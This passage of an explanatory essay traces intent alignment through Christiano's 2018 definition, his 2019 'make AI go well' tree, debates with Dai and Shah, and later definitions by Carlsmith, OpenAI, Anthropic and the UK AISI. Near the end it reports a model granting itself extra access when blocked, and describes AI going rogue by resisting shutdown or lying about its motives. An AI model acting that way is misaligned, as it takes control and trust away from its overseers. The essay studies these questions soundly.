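# Intent alignment as one branch in tree maps of making AI go well

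## What the maps are and the terms they use

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act as people want. Around 2019 and 2020, several alignment researchers drew tree diagrams of the wider task that alignment is part of. The best known has the goal "make AI go well" at the top. This goal branches into smaller problems, which branch again until they are small enough for one team to work on.

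Intent alignment is one of the upper boxes in the maps. An AI has it when it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. The operator is the person or group that the AI should serve, and authors differ on whether that means the user, the developer or society at large. The boxes beside intent alignment are competence, which is the AI's knowledge and ability, and coping with impacts, which covers AI's effects on society and is mostly the job of policymakers and institutions. Lower in the maps, intent alignment divides into problems about how engineers train models.

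Six people did much of the mapping or debated it. Paul Christiano drew the "make AI go well" map for a conference talk in 2019; the transcript, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), is dated April 3, 2020. At the time of the talk he was on OpenAI's safety team (Bergal, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, 2019), and by the time he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2021) he had moved to the Alignment Research Center. Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of the field, and later joined Google DeepMind. Evan Hubinger published a more detailed diagram of only the alignment part of the task in 2020. The same year, Andrew Critch and David Krueger objected that a picture of one person instructing one AI leaves out dangers that arise among many people and many AI systems. Jack Koch then redrew Christiano's tree to accommodate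 Hubinger's terms and Critch and Krueger's objection.

A map of this kind also divides labor. Work left outside the alignment box may fall to ordinary AI engineers, a government, or nobody. The harm from an omission depends on the kind of diagram.

### Sufficient parts and sorted lists

Suppose a traveler in London has to be in Paris by noon and draws a small tree. "Be in Paris by noon" goes at the top, and under it go three boxes: reach the airport by seven, hold a plane ticket, carry a valid passport. The tree amounts to a claim that whoever does all three things will arrive. In logical notation:

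(airport ∧ ticket ∧ passport) → Paris

Now rub out the passport box. The traveler can do everything left on the diagram and still watch the plane leave, and the two remaining boxes look exactly as sound as they did before. A diagram like this is a tree of sufficient parts: solve the parts and the whole is solved. One missing branch makes it false. (Even the full version has a hole, since the pilots may be on strike, which gives some idea of how hard it is to be sure that such a tree is complete.)

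The same traveler's packing list, with items under clothes, toiletries and papers, is an example of a sorted list of topics. Such a list helps people find things and see which ones are related. If it lacks a toothbrush, it is incomplete but not wrong, and the traveler can buy one in Paris. Packing everything on the list doesn't guarantee a good trip.

A sorted list and a tree of sufficient parts look alike on paper, since both are boxes joined by lines. When people mistake the list for the tree, they put a team on every box and believe they have covered the goal.

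Two other features of trees of sufficient parts matter for the alignment maps. First, some boxes are alternatives. Under "reach the airport" the traveler could write "taxi" and "bus", and either will do, whereas a ticket is useless without the passport. Computer scientists mark this difference in an and–or tree, where an arc joins the boxes that must all succeed. Without such marks, the reader has to work out which boxes are alternatives. Second, parts can be sufficient without being necessary. The traveler could also get to Paris by rail, so a closed airport does not prove that Paris is out of reach.

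Shah's first survey of the field, the 2020 talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, is a sorted list. Shah thought several other lines of work were relevant, among them safe exploration (learning by trial without disastrous errors) and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), but he left them out because he could not see where they fit in the graph. Such omissions do little harm in a survey, but they would be a serious gap in a tree of sufficient parts, because somebody would have to show that the goal can be reached without them. Shah and his colleagues were just as open about the limits of a later Google DeepMind paper that he led. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) into four areas and describes these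 as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Hubinger's diagram is explicitly a tree of sufficient parts, since he defined its arrows as logical implications.

One institution may want both kinds of map. The alignment team at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks proposals for aligning AI into sketches of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe, so its parts must together be enough to support that conclusion. The team's sketches are trees of sufficient parts, but they are admittedly unfinished, with missing parts left for future research. For its funding program, AISI instead arranged research questions by academic discipline so that specialists can skip to their own field, and it warned that longer entries are not necessarily more important. A few gaps hardly matter in this list because its purpose is to recruit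 people, whereas the sketches are meant to identify what is missing.

### Training, and what happens after it

To follow the lower branches of the maps, a reader needs to know roughly how engineers produce a modern AI model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that engineers choose an objective function and a learning algorithm rather than writing the model's behavior line by line. The objective function is a formula that scores how well the model is doing, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve that score. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It runs the model on some examples, computes the score, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each internal number would help, shifts all the numbers a little in the helpful direction, and repeats. The paper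 calls the score that guides this process the base objective.

The procedure rewards what the model does on the examples, regardless of why the model does it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a toy maze. An agent earns 1 point if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. A rule that gave 1 point for reaching something red instead would have produced the same scores in all of those mazes, so nobody can tell from the scores which of the two goals the agent has learned.

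Then the doors turn blue, and red objects that are not doors are added. An agent that learned to seek doors walks to the blue door, while one that learned to seek red things walks just as skillfully to a red object. The second agent's failure differs from that of an agent that gets lost and bumps into walls once the colors change, because the second agent has kept its skill but is using it for something nobody asked for.

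A model's training distribution is the range of situations it encounters in training, and distributional shift occurs when it later encounters something else. Shah gave another example, in which a model that learned to win at tic-tac-toe is set to play Connect Four. It might keep trying to get three in a row and lose badly. The maze and board game are hypothetical examples, which show that a model can have a perfect record in training and still have the wrong goal, but not how often this happens in real models. In 2025 Shah and colleagues still listed poor behavior outside the training distribution as a problem, even for developers who can tell good behavior from bad.

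The maps use two terms for the two places where things can go wrong. Outer alignment means that the base objective captures what people want. Inner alignment means that the trained model pursues the base objective. (Hubinger keeps "inner alignment" for models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, while Christiano uses it more broadly.)

Suppose that the owner in the maze example wants the agent to leave the building, but some of the doors open onto broom closets. If the score gives a point for any door, even an agent that finds doors perfectly will end up in a closet. This is an outer failure, because the score itself is wrong. The agent that heads for red objects is an inner failure in Christiano's broad sense, no matter how carefully the owner chose the score. Shah called the outer problem the specification problem and said that engineers usually proceed as if God had given them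 an infallible account of the right behavior in every situation, which they never have.

Solving both outer and inner alignment may be enough to align an AI without being necessary. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarizes researcher Alex Turner's argument against a three-step strategy: capture what people want in a scoring formula to a very high degree, train the AI on that formula, and get the AI to care only about doing well on it. Turner argued that each step contains either a serious difficulty that nobody had to take on or an assumption that nobody had to make. If he is right, a team that gets stuck on outer or inner alignment has not shown that aligned AI is impossible.

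### Why "prosaic" researchers wanted a map

All of this depends on the assumption that familiar training methods will produce advanced AI, which was contested in 2019. In 2016, Christiano had introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can reproduce human behavior and is built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the research program for aligning advanced AI on the assumption that engineers will build it with roughly today's learning methods.

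In 2016 Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than one in ten. He argued that this was enough to justify working on it, partly because prosaic AGI was more likely if powerful AI came soon, when early work would matter most. He also thought that researchers had little to gain by waiting, even though the right approach might depend on design details that nobody knows yet. If the most likely design has probability p, a researcher who bets on it has a chance p of having worked on the right thing, so knowing the design in advance could speed the work up by a factor of at most 1/p. If p is one quarter, the factor is four, which is a real loss but a modest one compared with years of doing nothing. Christiano added that the details most likely to be critical were large architectural choices, of which there are comparatively few.

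Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, expected prosaic alignment to fail. They thought people first had to understand intelligence far more deeply, and then design a system they understood. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since the claim covers every solution anyone might think of. He added that if the problem was hopeless, people needed to find out early, because the only protection left would be an agreement not to build such systems. The dispute was still open when Shah gave his talk. One of the disagreements he listed in the field was whether more computing power with current methods would lead to powerful AI or whether deep new insights were needed.

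The prosaic view, which expects today's methods to continue, makes a map possible because it lets people name many parts of the problem without waiting for a theory of intelligence. A training run has known stages: people want something, they write down a score, an algorithm fits a model to that score, and the model is used in situations that were not in its training. Outer and inner alignment come from this sequence. The map is useful because it helps people divide the work and see which projects depend on which guesses about the future. Shah made the related point that many research agendas make sense only in some possible worlds, so a researcher who stops believing in one world may have to change agendas.

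The bet has held up well. By 2025, Shah and colleagues could assume in planning for a leading AI company that the current paradigm would continue. They focused on models that learn by gradient descent, saw no fundamental obstacle to such models exceeding human ability, and found it plausible that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030.

### Two questions for each map

Shah began his survey with dangers that can arise even if no AI system intends any harm. AI may give rival states better and better ways of fighting, or speed up technology so much that humanity locks in values it would have outgrown. He mentioned a couple of proposals for dealing with these dangers, said he would not focus on them, and spent most of the talk on problems inside AI systems. That is reasonable for a short talk, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the other problems, and a map is incomplete without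 arrangements for them.

Christiano's map places outer alignment under intent alignment, as one of its parts. Shah's talk nearly reverses this, starting with the outer problem and treating building an agent that tries to be helpful as one of several ways to attack it. The two researchers have similar views and surveyed the same field about a year apart, and they may have differed only in presentation. A harder test of the dividing line between branches is whether people who know the facts about an AI system that has done something harmful can agree on which branch the failure belongs to.

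## Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment as trying to help

The maps' distinction between alignment and competence goes back to a short blog post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), in which Christiano called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The alignment problem is then the problem of building powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. Christiano warned that this definition was much narrower than some others. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not working out what the right thing is. An aligned AI would try to work that out too, and like a person it might fail.

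Researchers now call this property intent alignment. They needed the longer name because some of them already used "alignment" more broadly. The argument over the word was partly about which problems deserve people's time.

### An assistant who buys the wrong fruit

Christiano asked readers to picture a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. This assistant is aligned, and so is an AI that stands in the same relation to its operator. Neither has to be perfect. An aligned assistant might still:

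- misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at that moment;
- know too little about the world to foresee a bad side effect;
- know too little about H's preferences to realize that a side effect is bad;
- build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

Building an unaligned AI is a much worse slip than the others. A misheard instruction usually costs an afternoon, whereas this assistant has produced the very danger that alignment research exists to prevent, and has been aligned the whole time. So Christiano never promised that an aligned AI would be a safe one. His definition concerns motives, and all four errors come from gaps in knowledge or ability. An assistant who learned everything there is to know about H would make fewer mistakes and be a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. (Some minimum of ability is still necessary. If an assistant cannot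 recognize H or communicate with H, Christiano thought, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned.)

Christiano made the definition more exact with a distinction from philosophy. Take the sentence "Ann wants to marry the tallest man in the village". Read *de dicto* (about what is said), it means that Ann is after height and will take whoever turns out to be tallest. Read *de re* (about the thing), it means that Ann wants a particular man, who happens to be the tallest. Now suppose that A believes H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Is A trying to do what H wants? The two readings come apart:

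- *De re:* there is some x such that H wants x and A is trying to do x.
- *De dicto:* A is trying to bring it about that, for some x, H wants x and A does x.

The *de re* reading is false, because A is trying to buy apples and H does not want apples. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, which is true, so A is aligned even though it bought the wrong fruit.

H can't tell from the groceries alone which kind of assistant A is, because an assistant who takes a commission from an apple grower would bring home the same apples. Applying the definition requires knowing something about why A acted, just as the owner of the maze agent in the red-door example had to know more than its score.

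Christiano treated asking H first as another choice that H has preferences about. An aligned A weighs how much the decision matters to H, how sure it is of its guess, and how annoying the question would be. In rough terms, A should ask when (1 − p) × L is greater than c, where p is A's confidence in its guess, L is the harm to H from a wrong guess, and c is the harm from an interruption. Suppose p is 90 percent, H would lose five minutes if A bought the wrong fruit, and a phone call would take one minute of H's time. The expected loss from guessing is half a minute, so A should just buy the apples. If H might be allergic to apples, L is very large and A should call. A can also get this decision wrong, for instance by not understanding when it is acceptable to interrupt, and still be aligned.

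### What "trying" and "wants" leave open

Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". He expected it to correspond to some more precise concept, but thought that it might not be clear whether it did until the field had made significant progress.

One difficulty with the definition is the word "trying", since it is unclear how to apply ideas like intention or motive to an AI system. Christiano rejected the assumption that an AI is trying to maximize whatever score its training used. He compared training to evolution, which optimized humans for reproductive fitness without giving them an incentive to maximize it.

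He thought that "what H wants" was even more problematic. He wrote that working out what the phrase means, in a form that could guide an AI's behavior, is part of the alignment problem, because without it nobody can build an AI that tries to do what H wants. This seems a little inconsistent with his statement that figuring out the right thing to do is not part of the problem. Presumably he meant to include defining what it is for H to want something, but not finding out what H wants in a given case.

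The definition depends on what "want" means. Suppose H asks for something harmful because H is mistaken about H's own values. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had debated these questions with Christiano before, took the definition to imply that an AI which obeyed would be aligned. Christiano answered that he meant "want" in an idealized sense that is hard to define, not as H's current opinion. Dai replied that most readers would take "want" to mean what a person currently thinks they want, and advised him to add an adjective. On a map of the field, the alignment box holds mostly engineering if "want" has its everyday sense, but the idealized sense brings in a good deal of moral philosophy.

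The definition clearly excludes confinement. Christiano had earlier written about "the AI control problem", a term he took from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He understood control as coping with the possibility that an AI has different preferences from its operator. One way to cope is alignment, which means making sure the preferences never diverge. Another is locking the AI in a very secure box, so work on boxes is not alignment work, even if the boxes are effective. In 2018 Christiano saw a tentative consensus in favor of preventing the divergence.

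### Shah's two ways to split the problem

Christiano's post said little about why anyone should divide the problem here rather than elsewhere. Rohin Shah gave reasons in a reply that several readers found clearer than the post. He compared two ways of dividing the task of building AI that does what people want.

Researchers had mostly been splitting it into definition and optimization. First you define the behavior you want, then you figure out how to get it. The usual mathematical model was an expected utility maximizer, an agent that gives each outcome o a utility U(o) and picks the action a with the highest value of

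Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action. The definition half of the task is finding the right U. The optimization half is building something that reliably picks the best action. Shah read Christiano as proposing a different split, into motivation and competence: build an AI that is trying to do what people want, then make it capable enough to succeed.

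His main reason for preferring to split the problem into motivation and competence was that this puts the major, urgent difficulty in motivation alone. An AI that is trying to help will still make mistakes, but they seem much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He allowed for Christiano's exception, an aligned AI that builds an unaligned successor. If the problem is instead split into definition and optimization, a serious error in either half can be fatal, so both need solving.

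Errors in U also have different effects from errors in motivation. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody optimizes for it. Suppose U is right about a million possible plans except for ten terrible ones, which it ranks at the very top. An agent that picks plans at random will choose a terrible one once in 100,000 tries, while an agent that picks the highest-ranked plan will choose one every time. So a definition that is almost right can produce a disaster, and more capable optimization makes that more likely. Shah thought slightly flawed motivation might be less dangerous, since an AI that mostly wants to help may accept correction and so move toward better motives over time. He added that this depends a lot on what "slightly" means.

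Christiano also appealed to ordinary experience. It is much easier to imagine a person who sincerely tries to help somebody else than one who could work out the best possible behavior for somebody else's goals, or carry it out. People therefore seem to solve the motivation problem but neither of the other two. This is encouraging, but people share a biology and grow up among other people, so their example may be weak evidence about what gradient descent produces.

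The remaining reasons were more practical. Fairly weak systems can be described in terms of motives, though a program that recognizes handwritten digits cannot. Describing an AI this way also leaves room for it to interact with a person during the work, as when the assistant phones about the fruit, whereas the definition approach makes such conversation awkward to include. Researchers had also spent a long time modeling AI systems as expected utility maximizers, which had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

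Shah acknowledged that motivation is an informal idea, while expected utility comes with well-developed mathematics, and that so little work had used the new split that nobody could be sure of progress. Many researchers would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will act like an expected utility maximizer. If they are right, much of the split's advantage disappears, because an AI with slightly flawed motives is then an AI maximizing a slightly wrong U. Shah did not find that argument compelling and later wrote a longer reply to it.

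The distinction between motivation and competence determines what belongs in the alignment branch. Within that branch, Christiano's 2019 map has a split between outer and inner alignment, which closely resembles the older split between definition and optimization.

### Dai's objection

Dai thought Shah's explanation was very good and agreed with most of it. But he objected that the split moves problems he considered crucial and urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", which implies that they matter less. His two examples were helping people better understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He wrote that separating motivation from competence might be a useful way to break up a large problem, but that it doesn't separate the urgent parts from the rest. Even using the word "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt to him like agreeing to Christiano's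 priorities.

Shah answered that motivation probably does contain the most urgent part. He thought it should be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realize that it ought to help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. He was less optimistic about manipulation, since defending against it probably takes great competence and the defender cannot put off acquiring that competence, but he thought this problem was further away and so less urgent. He would have been happy to use the split without implying anything about urgency, though he suspected it was too late to separate the split from that implication.

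Dai had a strong reply to the first point. He said that realizing one should help is easy, but helping is much harder, and that the advice to avoid irreversible actions assumes some knowledge of what people value. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might think that every resource not spent on preventing the colonization of space is an irreversible loss. An AI that is only slightly uncertain about people's values can avoid the actions that look irreversible on any plausible view, but if it is very uncertain, almost any action might qualify. So Shah's plan for postponing the problem works only if the AI has already solved a fair part of it. Dai also asked why manipulation should be a more distant problem, and argued that people should study it now in any case, if only to find out whether it is hard enough to justify delaying advanced AI.

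In the same reply Dai described how AI systems that are trying to help might still corrupt the values of the people they serve. Machine-learning models often go wrong on inputs unlike their training data, and he saw no reason to think that human values are more reliable. Helpful AI systems could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. They could offer new pleasures that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, like much stronger versions of video games and social media. Their search for ways to improve the world could in effect be a search for situations in which human judgment fails. They could also respond to requests for moral arguments with ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepted that some of this would happen without AI, but expected AI to advance the dangerous technologies faster than people learned to handle them.

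Christiano agreed with Dai that a definition is a bad way to smuggle in priorities among research problems, and said he should not have written that the broader definition includes many problems that are "much less urgent". He still thought the problems were conceptually different and wanted to discuss them separately, so that people could compare their importance openly. Later in the same exchange he promised to soften the post, but then decided that its wording reflected what he meant, and the sentence about urgency is still there.

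Christiano put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective years" at more than one in three, and guessed that in those scenarios alignment failures would destroy perhaps 20 percent of the future's total value. One third of 20 percent, spread over 20 years, comes to about 0.3 percent of the future's value per year. He thought work on how society's values change might be about ten times less cost-effective than alignment work. One reason was that an aligned AI could look after a person's interests in a competitive world while that person reflected in peace and took control later. Another was that most people do not seem to care how their values drift, and research will not change that.

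Dai thought that corrupted values were about as large a risk as badly motivated AI, with each above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived in that period. By his count, about 20 people worked full-time on AI motivation and none on the corruption of values. He pointed out that if headcount should be roughly proportional to risk, even a risk ten times smaller would deserve two people. Christiano disagreed widely with Dai about the size of the danger, but he agreed that the ratio should be about ten to one rather than 20 to 0.

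Christiano's definition was too new to have caused the neglect, but Dai identified a risk of using it. Once "alignment" is the name of the important problem, someone has to argue separately for the importance of anything the definition leaves out.

### The older, wider meaning

Dai also complained that "alignment" already had a meaning. In *AI alignment*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) had used it for the whole research topic of how to develop advanced AI systems such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), included even the debate over how rapidly an AI might gain new capabilities. He compared advanced AI to a rocket, which has to point in a particular direction once built. He called the narrower task of matching an AI's preferences to human ones "the value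 alignment problem", a term from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The disagreement extended beyond the label to whether to draw a line between competence and alignment at all. Yudkowsky argued that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what it is to build a bridge. In the same way, he thought, the problem does not divide into building an advanced AI and then somehow getting good outcomes from it.

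Christiano thought the broad definition was extremely bad. Almost everybody in AI believes that their work helps AI produce good outcomes, so the definition would count almost all of them as working on alignment. It would include making an AI better at politics so that it does not start a war by accident, which few people at the time would have called value alignment. He also argued that his definition matched how people already used the term. Nearly all the topics on the Arbital page were about pointing an AI in a direction, and MIRI had earlier called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he took to be close to his own definition. Dai disagreed about MIRI's phrase, because "reliably" suggests the *de re* reading. Most people would say that the assistant who correctly brings oranges pursues beneficial goals more reliably than the one who brings apples.

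Christiano eventually conceded the question of who came first. He had believed that the Arbital page was later than his own usage, but acknowledged that he had misread its date. The page dates from March 2015, and Yudkowsky last revised it in January 2017. Christiano said that he had switched from "control" to "alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He understood Bensinger to want the word to refer to the relation between developers and the AI they build, but later thought that he had misunderstood him.

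According to Bensinger, MIRI had called its subject "Friendly AI", meaning the full technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim, but the name made it sound as if the problem was only about giving an AI good values. MIRI therefore worked with Russell to introduce a blander word, "alignment". But Russell, and later Christiano, had a different idea of what the word should mean, and MIRI failed to coordinate with Russell in time. Bensinger has since given up on a uniform meaning and recommends saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters. He rejects the idea that "alignment" obviously had to be about intentions, pointing out that people who hear that Russia and China are aligned do not conclude that Russia cares about China as much as China cares about itself. Another participant in that discussion found it odd to call an AI aligned if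 it desperately wanted to murder everyone but could not get away with it.

Dai and Christiano nearly agreed to use "beneficial AI" as the broad term and "alignment" as the narrow one, but Dai would accept this only if everyone switched, and not everyone did. According to Dai, the exchange led Christiano to start saying "intent alignment". LessWrong's wiki still had Yudkowsky's broad definition of alignment in 2025.

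In 2023 David Krueger agreed with Christiano about how to use the word and with Dai about the danger. He listed three things that people mean by alignment: getting AI to do what we want, getting AI to *try* to do what we want, and the whole effort to stop AI from causing human extinction. He wanted to reserve the word for the second. If alignment means getting AI to do what we want, outsiders can fairly ask whether most AI research is already about that. If it means preventing extinction, the word suggests that alignment is the only way to do so, when governance, coordination and other technical work, such as methods for checking an AI's values, can also help.

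Krueger also doubted that intent alignment always makes the world safer. A modest improvement in it might mainly increase the demand for AI. Even perfect intent alignment might not be enough. He wrote that if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, the world might end by noon. An aligned AI gives its operator more power to act, and the danger then depends on what all the operators do. The branch for coping with impacts has to address that danger.

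Another proposal, from *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, was to replace the ambiguous word "alignment" with "aimability", for making AI do what its creator or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft", for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. It says nearly all technical alignment research is about aimability. The two terms separate good aims from bad ones, but they do not isolate the AI's motives, because an AI that tries and fails through incompetence is not doing what anybody intended.

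### How the word is used in 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s many more people were using the word "alignment", and most of them had never read the argument. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* traces the change to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate words if a user gave it the beginning of a bilingual list to continue, but it did not follow instructions. It had the ability but still had to learn to act as if it wanted to help. This gap in a real product partly vindicated Shah's split between motivation and competence. Companies then needed alignment techniques to sell their models, and researchers began to use the word for getting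 language models to do what people want.

Krueger objects to this drift, since an AI can fail to do what you want because it does not know how. Yet in the same post he describes intent alignment in terms of behavior, as the AI behaving as intended. He had asked the field to keep the word "alignment" for trying and still made this slip, so it is unsurprising that others do too. Krueger also worries that when developers say their model is aligned, they usually mean that it seems aligned to them. Christiano's definition makes this worry more serious, because motives are harder to check than behavior and claims about them need more evidence.

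To compare the current definitions, suppose a user asks an AI agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder it had no way of knowing the user still needed. By Christiano's definition the agent is aligned because it was trying to do what the user wanted, like the AI in his example that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith deliberately sets motives aside and starts from two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AI systems that have gone rogue end up as the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. To solve the alignment problem, people must achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and be able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely. An AI has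 gone rogue when it seeks power in problematic ways, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its motives, and neither its user nor its designer intended this. The AI that deleted the folder has not gone rogue by this definition, and an AI general does not go rogue merely by carrying out an invasion for a dictator who wanted one.

Under Carlsmith's definition, unlike Christiano's, limits on what an AI can do count toward a solution if they help make it safe, and Carlsmith expects them to play a role. (Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls its agenda for this kind of work "control", the term Christiano gave up.) Carlsmith also does not require "complete alignment", meaning AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. His definition still uses the idea of trying, because the standard for drawing out an AI's abilities is how well it would perform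 if it were trying its best to do the task in the desired way.

It is unclear where Dai's problems fit in this scheme. One of the benefits Carlsmith cares about most is help with wise decisions that involve difficult ethical and philosophical questions. This is a larger-scale version of Shah's earlier reply, which was to get safe AI first and let it help with the rest. But Carlsmith also admits that manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate persuasion, and that some borderline cases might have existential stakes. For those cases, people may have to decide in advance what counts as manipulation, or build AI that can reflect on it as they would, which takes competence as well as good motives.

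OpenAI uses the term "alignment" broadly. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the company aimed to make AI "aligned with human values and follow human intent". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now defines misalignment failures as behavior or actions "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". One of its examples is an AI acting for its user with unintended negative consequences, so the deleted folder and at least some of the honest errors on Christiano's list count as misalignment. Influencing people to do things they would otherwise not do also counts, so manipulation is again part of alignment, as Dai wanted. OpenAI puts slow changes in what a society values, or "shifts in dominant values", under societal disruption, which it treats as a separate category, as it does human misuse. It expects societies to find democratic ways of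 deciding about such trade-offs.

Among these institutions, Anthropic comes closest to Christiano. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt is to succeed. It treats only the chance of an attempt as a matter of alignment, and covers confinement and surveillance in a separate assessment of monitoring and security. The report's threat model excludes misuse and "honest mistakes", so it would not cover the deleted folder. But instead of H's wants, Anthropic's standard is whether an action is contrary to Claude's constitution, the document in which the company sets out how the model should behave, or is otherwise self-evidently undesirable.

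Two details in the report show how much the distinction between making an honest mistake and not trying to help still matters. First, Anthropic uses the model widely in its own research and in training other models. An honest mistake there could lead an aligned AI to help build an unaligned one, which is the worst item on Christiano's list and lies outside this threat model. Second, Anthropic observed the model taking misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, such as giving itself more access when something blocked it. The actions alone don't show whether the model was trying to do what its user wanted. If it had good reason to know that the user would object, it wasn't. If it didn't know, it made an honest mistake, like the AI in Christiano's example that buys the wrong fruit.

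The British government defines alignment by behavior. Its February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes alignment as steering advanced AI systems to reliably act as people intend, "without unintentional or harmful behaviours". The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the web page of a research fund that began in 2025, uses almost the same words. This definition is closer to what Hubinger called impact alignment in 2020, and under it the deleted folder is an alignment failure whatever its cause. A wide definition suits the fund, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round and invites researchers from computer science to cognitive science. The same wording would be riskier on a map that is supposed to show sufficient parts, because a team could treat alignment as covered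 by work on making AI systems more reliable while nobody studied what those systems were trying to do.

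## Christiano's 2019 map of making AI go well

In a 2019 talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global in San Francisco, Christiano placed his narrow sense of alignment within a larger plan. His main slide was a tree with "make AI go well" at the top. He later posted the tree online for people who wanted to see how intent alignment fits into that goal and how his own research fits into intent alignment. He added that he often wished people were clearer about some of these distinctions.

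On the slide he highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time. Bold type in this outline follows his own work down the tree:

- Make AI go well
  - Make AI competent
  - **Make AI aligned**
    - Pay the alignment tax
      - Persuade the people who decide to care about alignment
      - Negotiate agreements to pay
    - **Reduce the alignment tax**
      - Advance algorithms that are already alignable
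      - **Make existing algorithms alignable**
        - Planning
        - Deduction
        - **Learning**
          - **Outer alignment**
            - Learn from a teacher
              - Imitate the teacher's behavior
              - Learn from the teacher's feedback
              - Infer the teacher's preferences
            - **Go beyond the teacher**
              - Extrapolate from what the teacher showed
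              - Infer the teacher's real preferences, allowing for mistakes
              - **Build a better teacher**
          - Inner alignment
            - Adversarial training, transparency, verification
  - Cope with the impacts of AI

Christiano gave alignment far more detail than the other two top-level branches because he worked on it. The amount of detail doesn't show how much each problem matters or how many people work on it. Competence has by far the most people working on it.

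### Competence without good motives

An AI that helps run a hospital has to know medicine and keep working when this year's flu season differs from last year's. Both requirements are part of competence. AI cannot go well without competence, but nearly everyone in the AI industry is already working on it, so one more safety researcher would add little.

Progress on competence can also make matters worse. A system too weak to do much damage does not threaten humanity's survival, whatever it is trying to do. On AXRP, Christiano imagined an AI that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. The future is then some compromise between the two, and if the AI is far more competent than people, the compromise may be nearly all paperclips. He thought a bad employee was a decent metaphor for such an AI, though he suspected that some other alignment researchers would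 disagree. A company can usually survive a bad employee because its managers are about as capable as the employee, whereas people would be much less capable than the AI.

A tree of this kind doesn't show what order to do the work in, but the order matters. Building a very competent AI without aligning it may be much worse than buying a plane ticket to Paris without having a passport, which only wastes some money.

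Christiano described intent alignment as perhaps the minimum anyone would want from an AI, because the AI is at least trying. Shah, who summarized the slide for his newsletter, broadly agreed with giving motives their own branch, as he had in his reply to Christiano's 2018 post. He hoped that a system with the right motives would check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions. Making its abilities reliable would then be less important, because gaps in them would lead the system to ask questions rather than cause disasters.

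As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI makes 1,000 irreversible decisions a year for a company, and its own judgment would be wrong in 20 of them. If it never asks anyone, the company suffers 20 permanent mistakes. If it instead recognizes 95 percent of irreversible decisions as irreversible and asks before making them, and the people it asks always answer correctly, only one of the 20 mistakes gets through on average, even though the AI's judgment is no better than before.

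That one mistake still happens because the AI did not realize it was about to do something irreversible, which is a failure of competence. Shah's argument therefore replaces a large competence problem with a smaller one, knowing when to ask. Even this may be hard because, as Dai points out, an AI needs some grasp of what people value before it can tell which losses are permanent. The people also have to give good answers, which gets harder as the AI's work moves further beyond their understanding.

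Shah also made an exception for the AI's motives. An AI that helps in 99 kinds of situation and turns against its operator in the hundredth is dangerous however well it performs, so researchers still have to make its alignment reliable. Engineers use some of the same techniques to make an AI's abilities reliable, so work on competence and work on alignment do not always differ in method.

### The alignment tax

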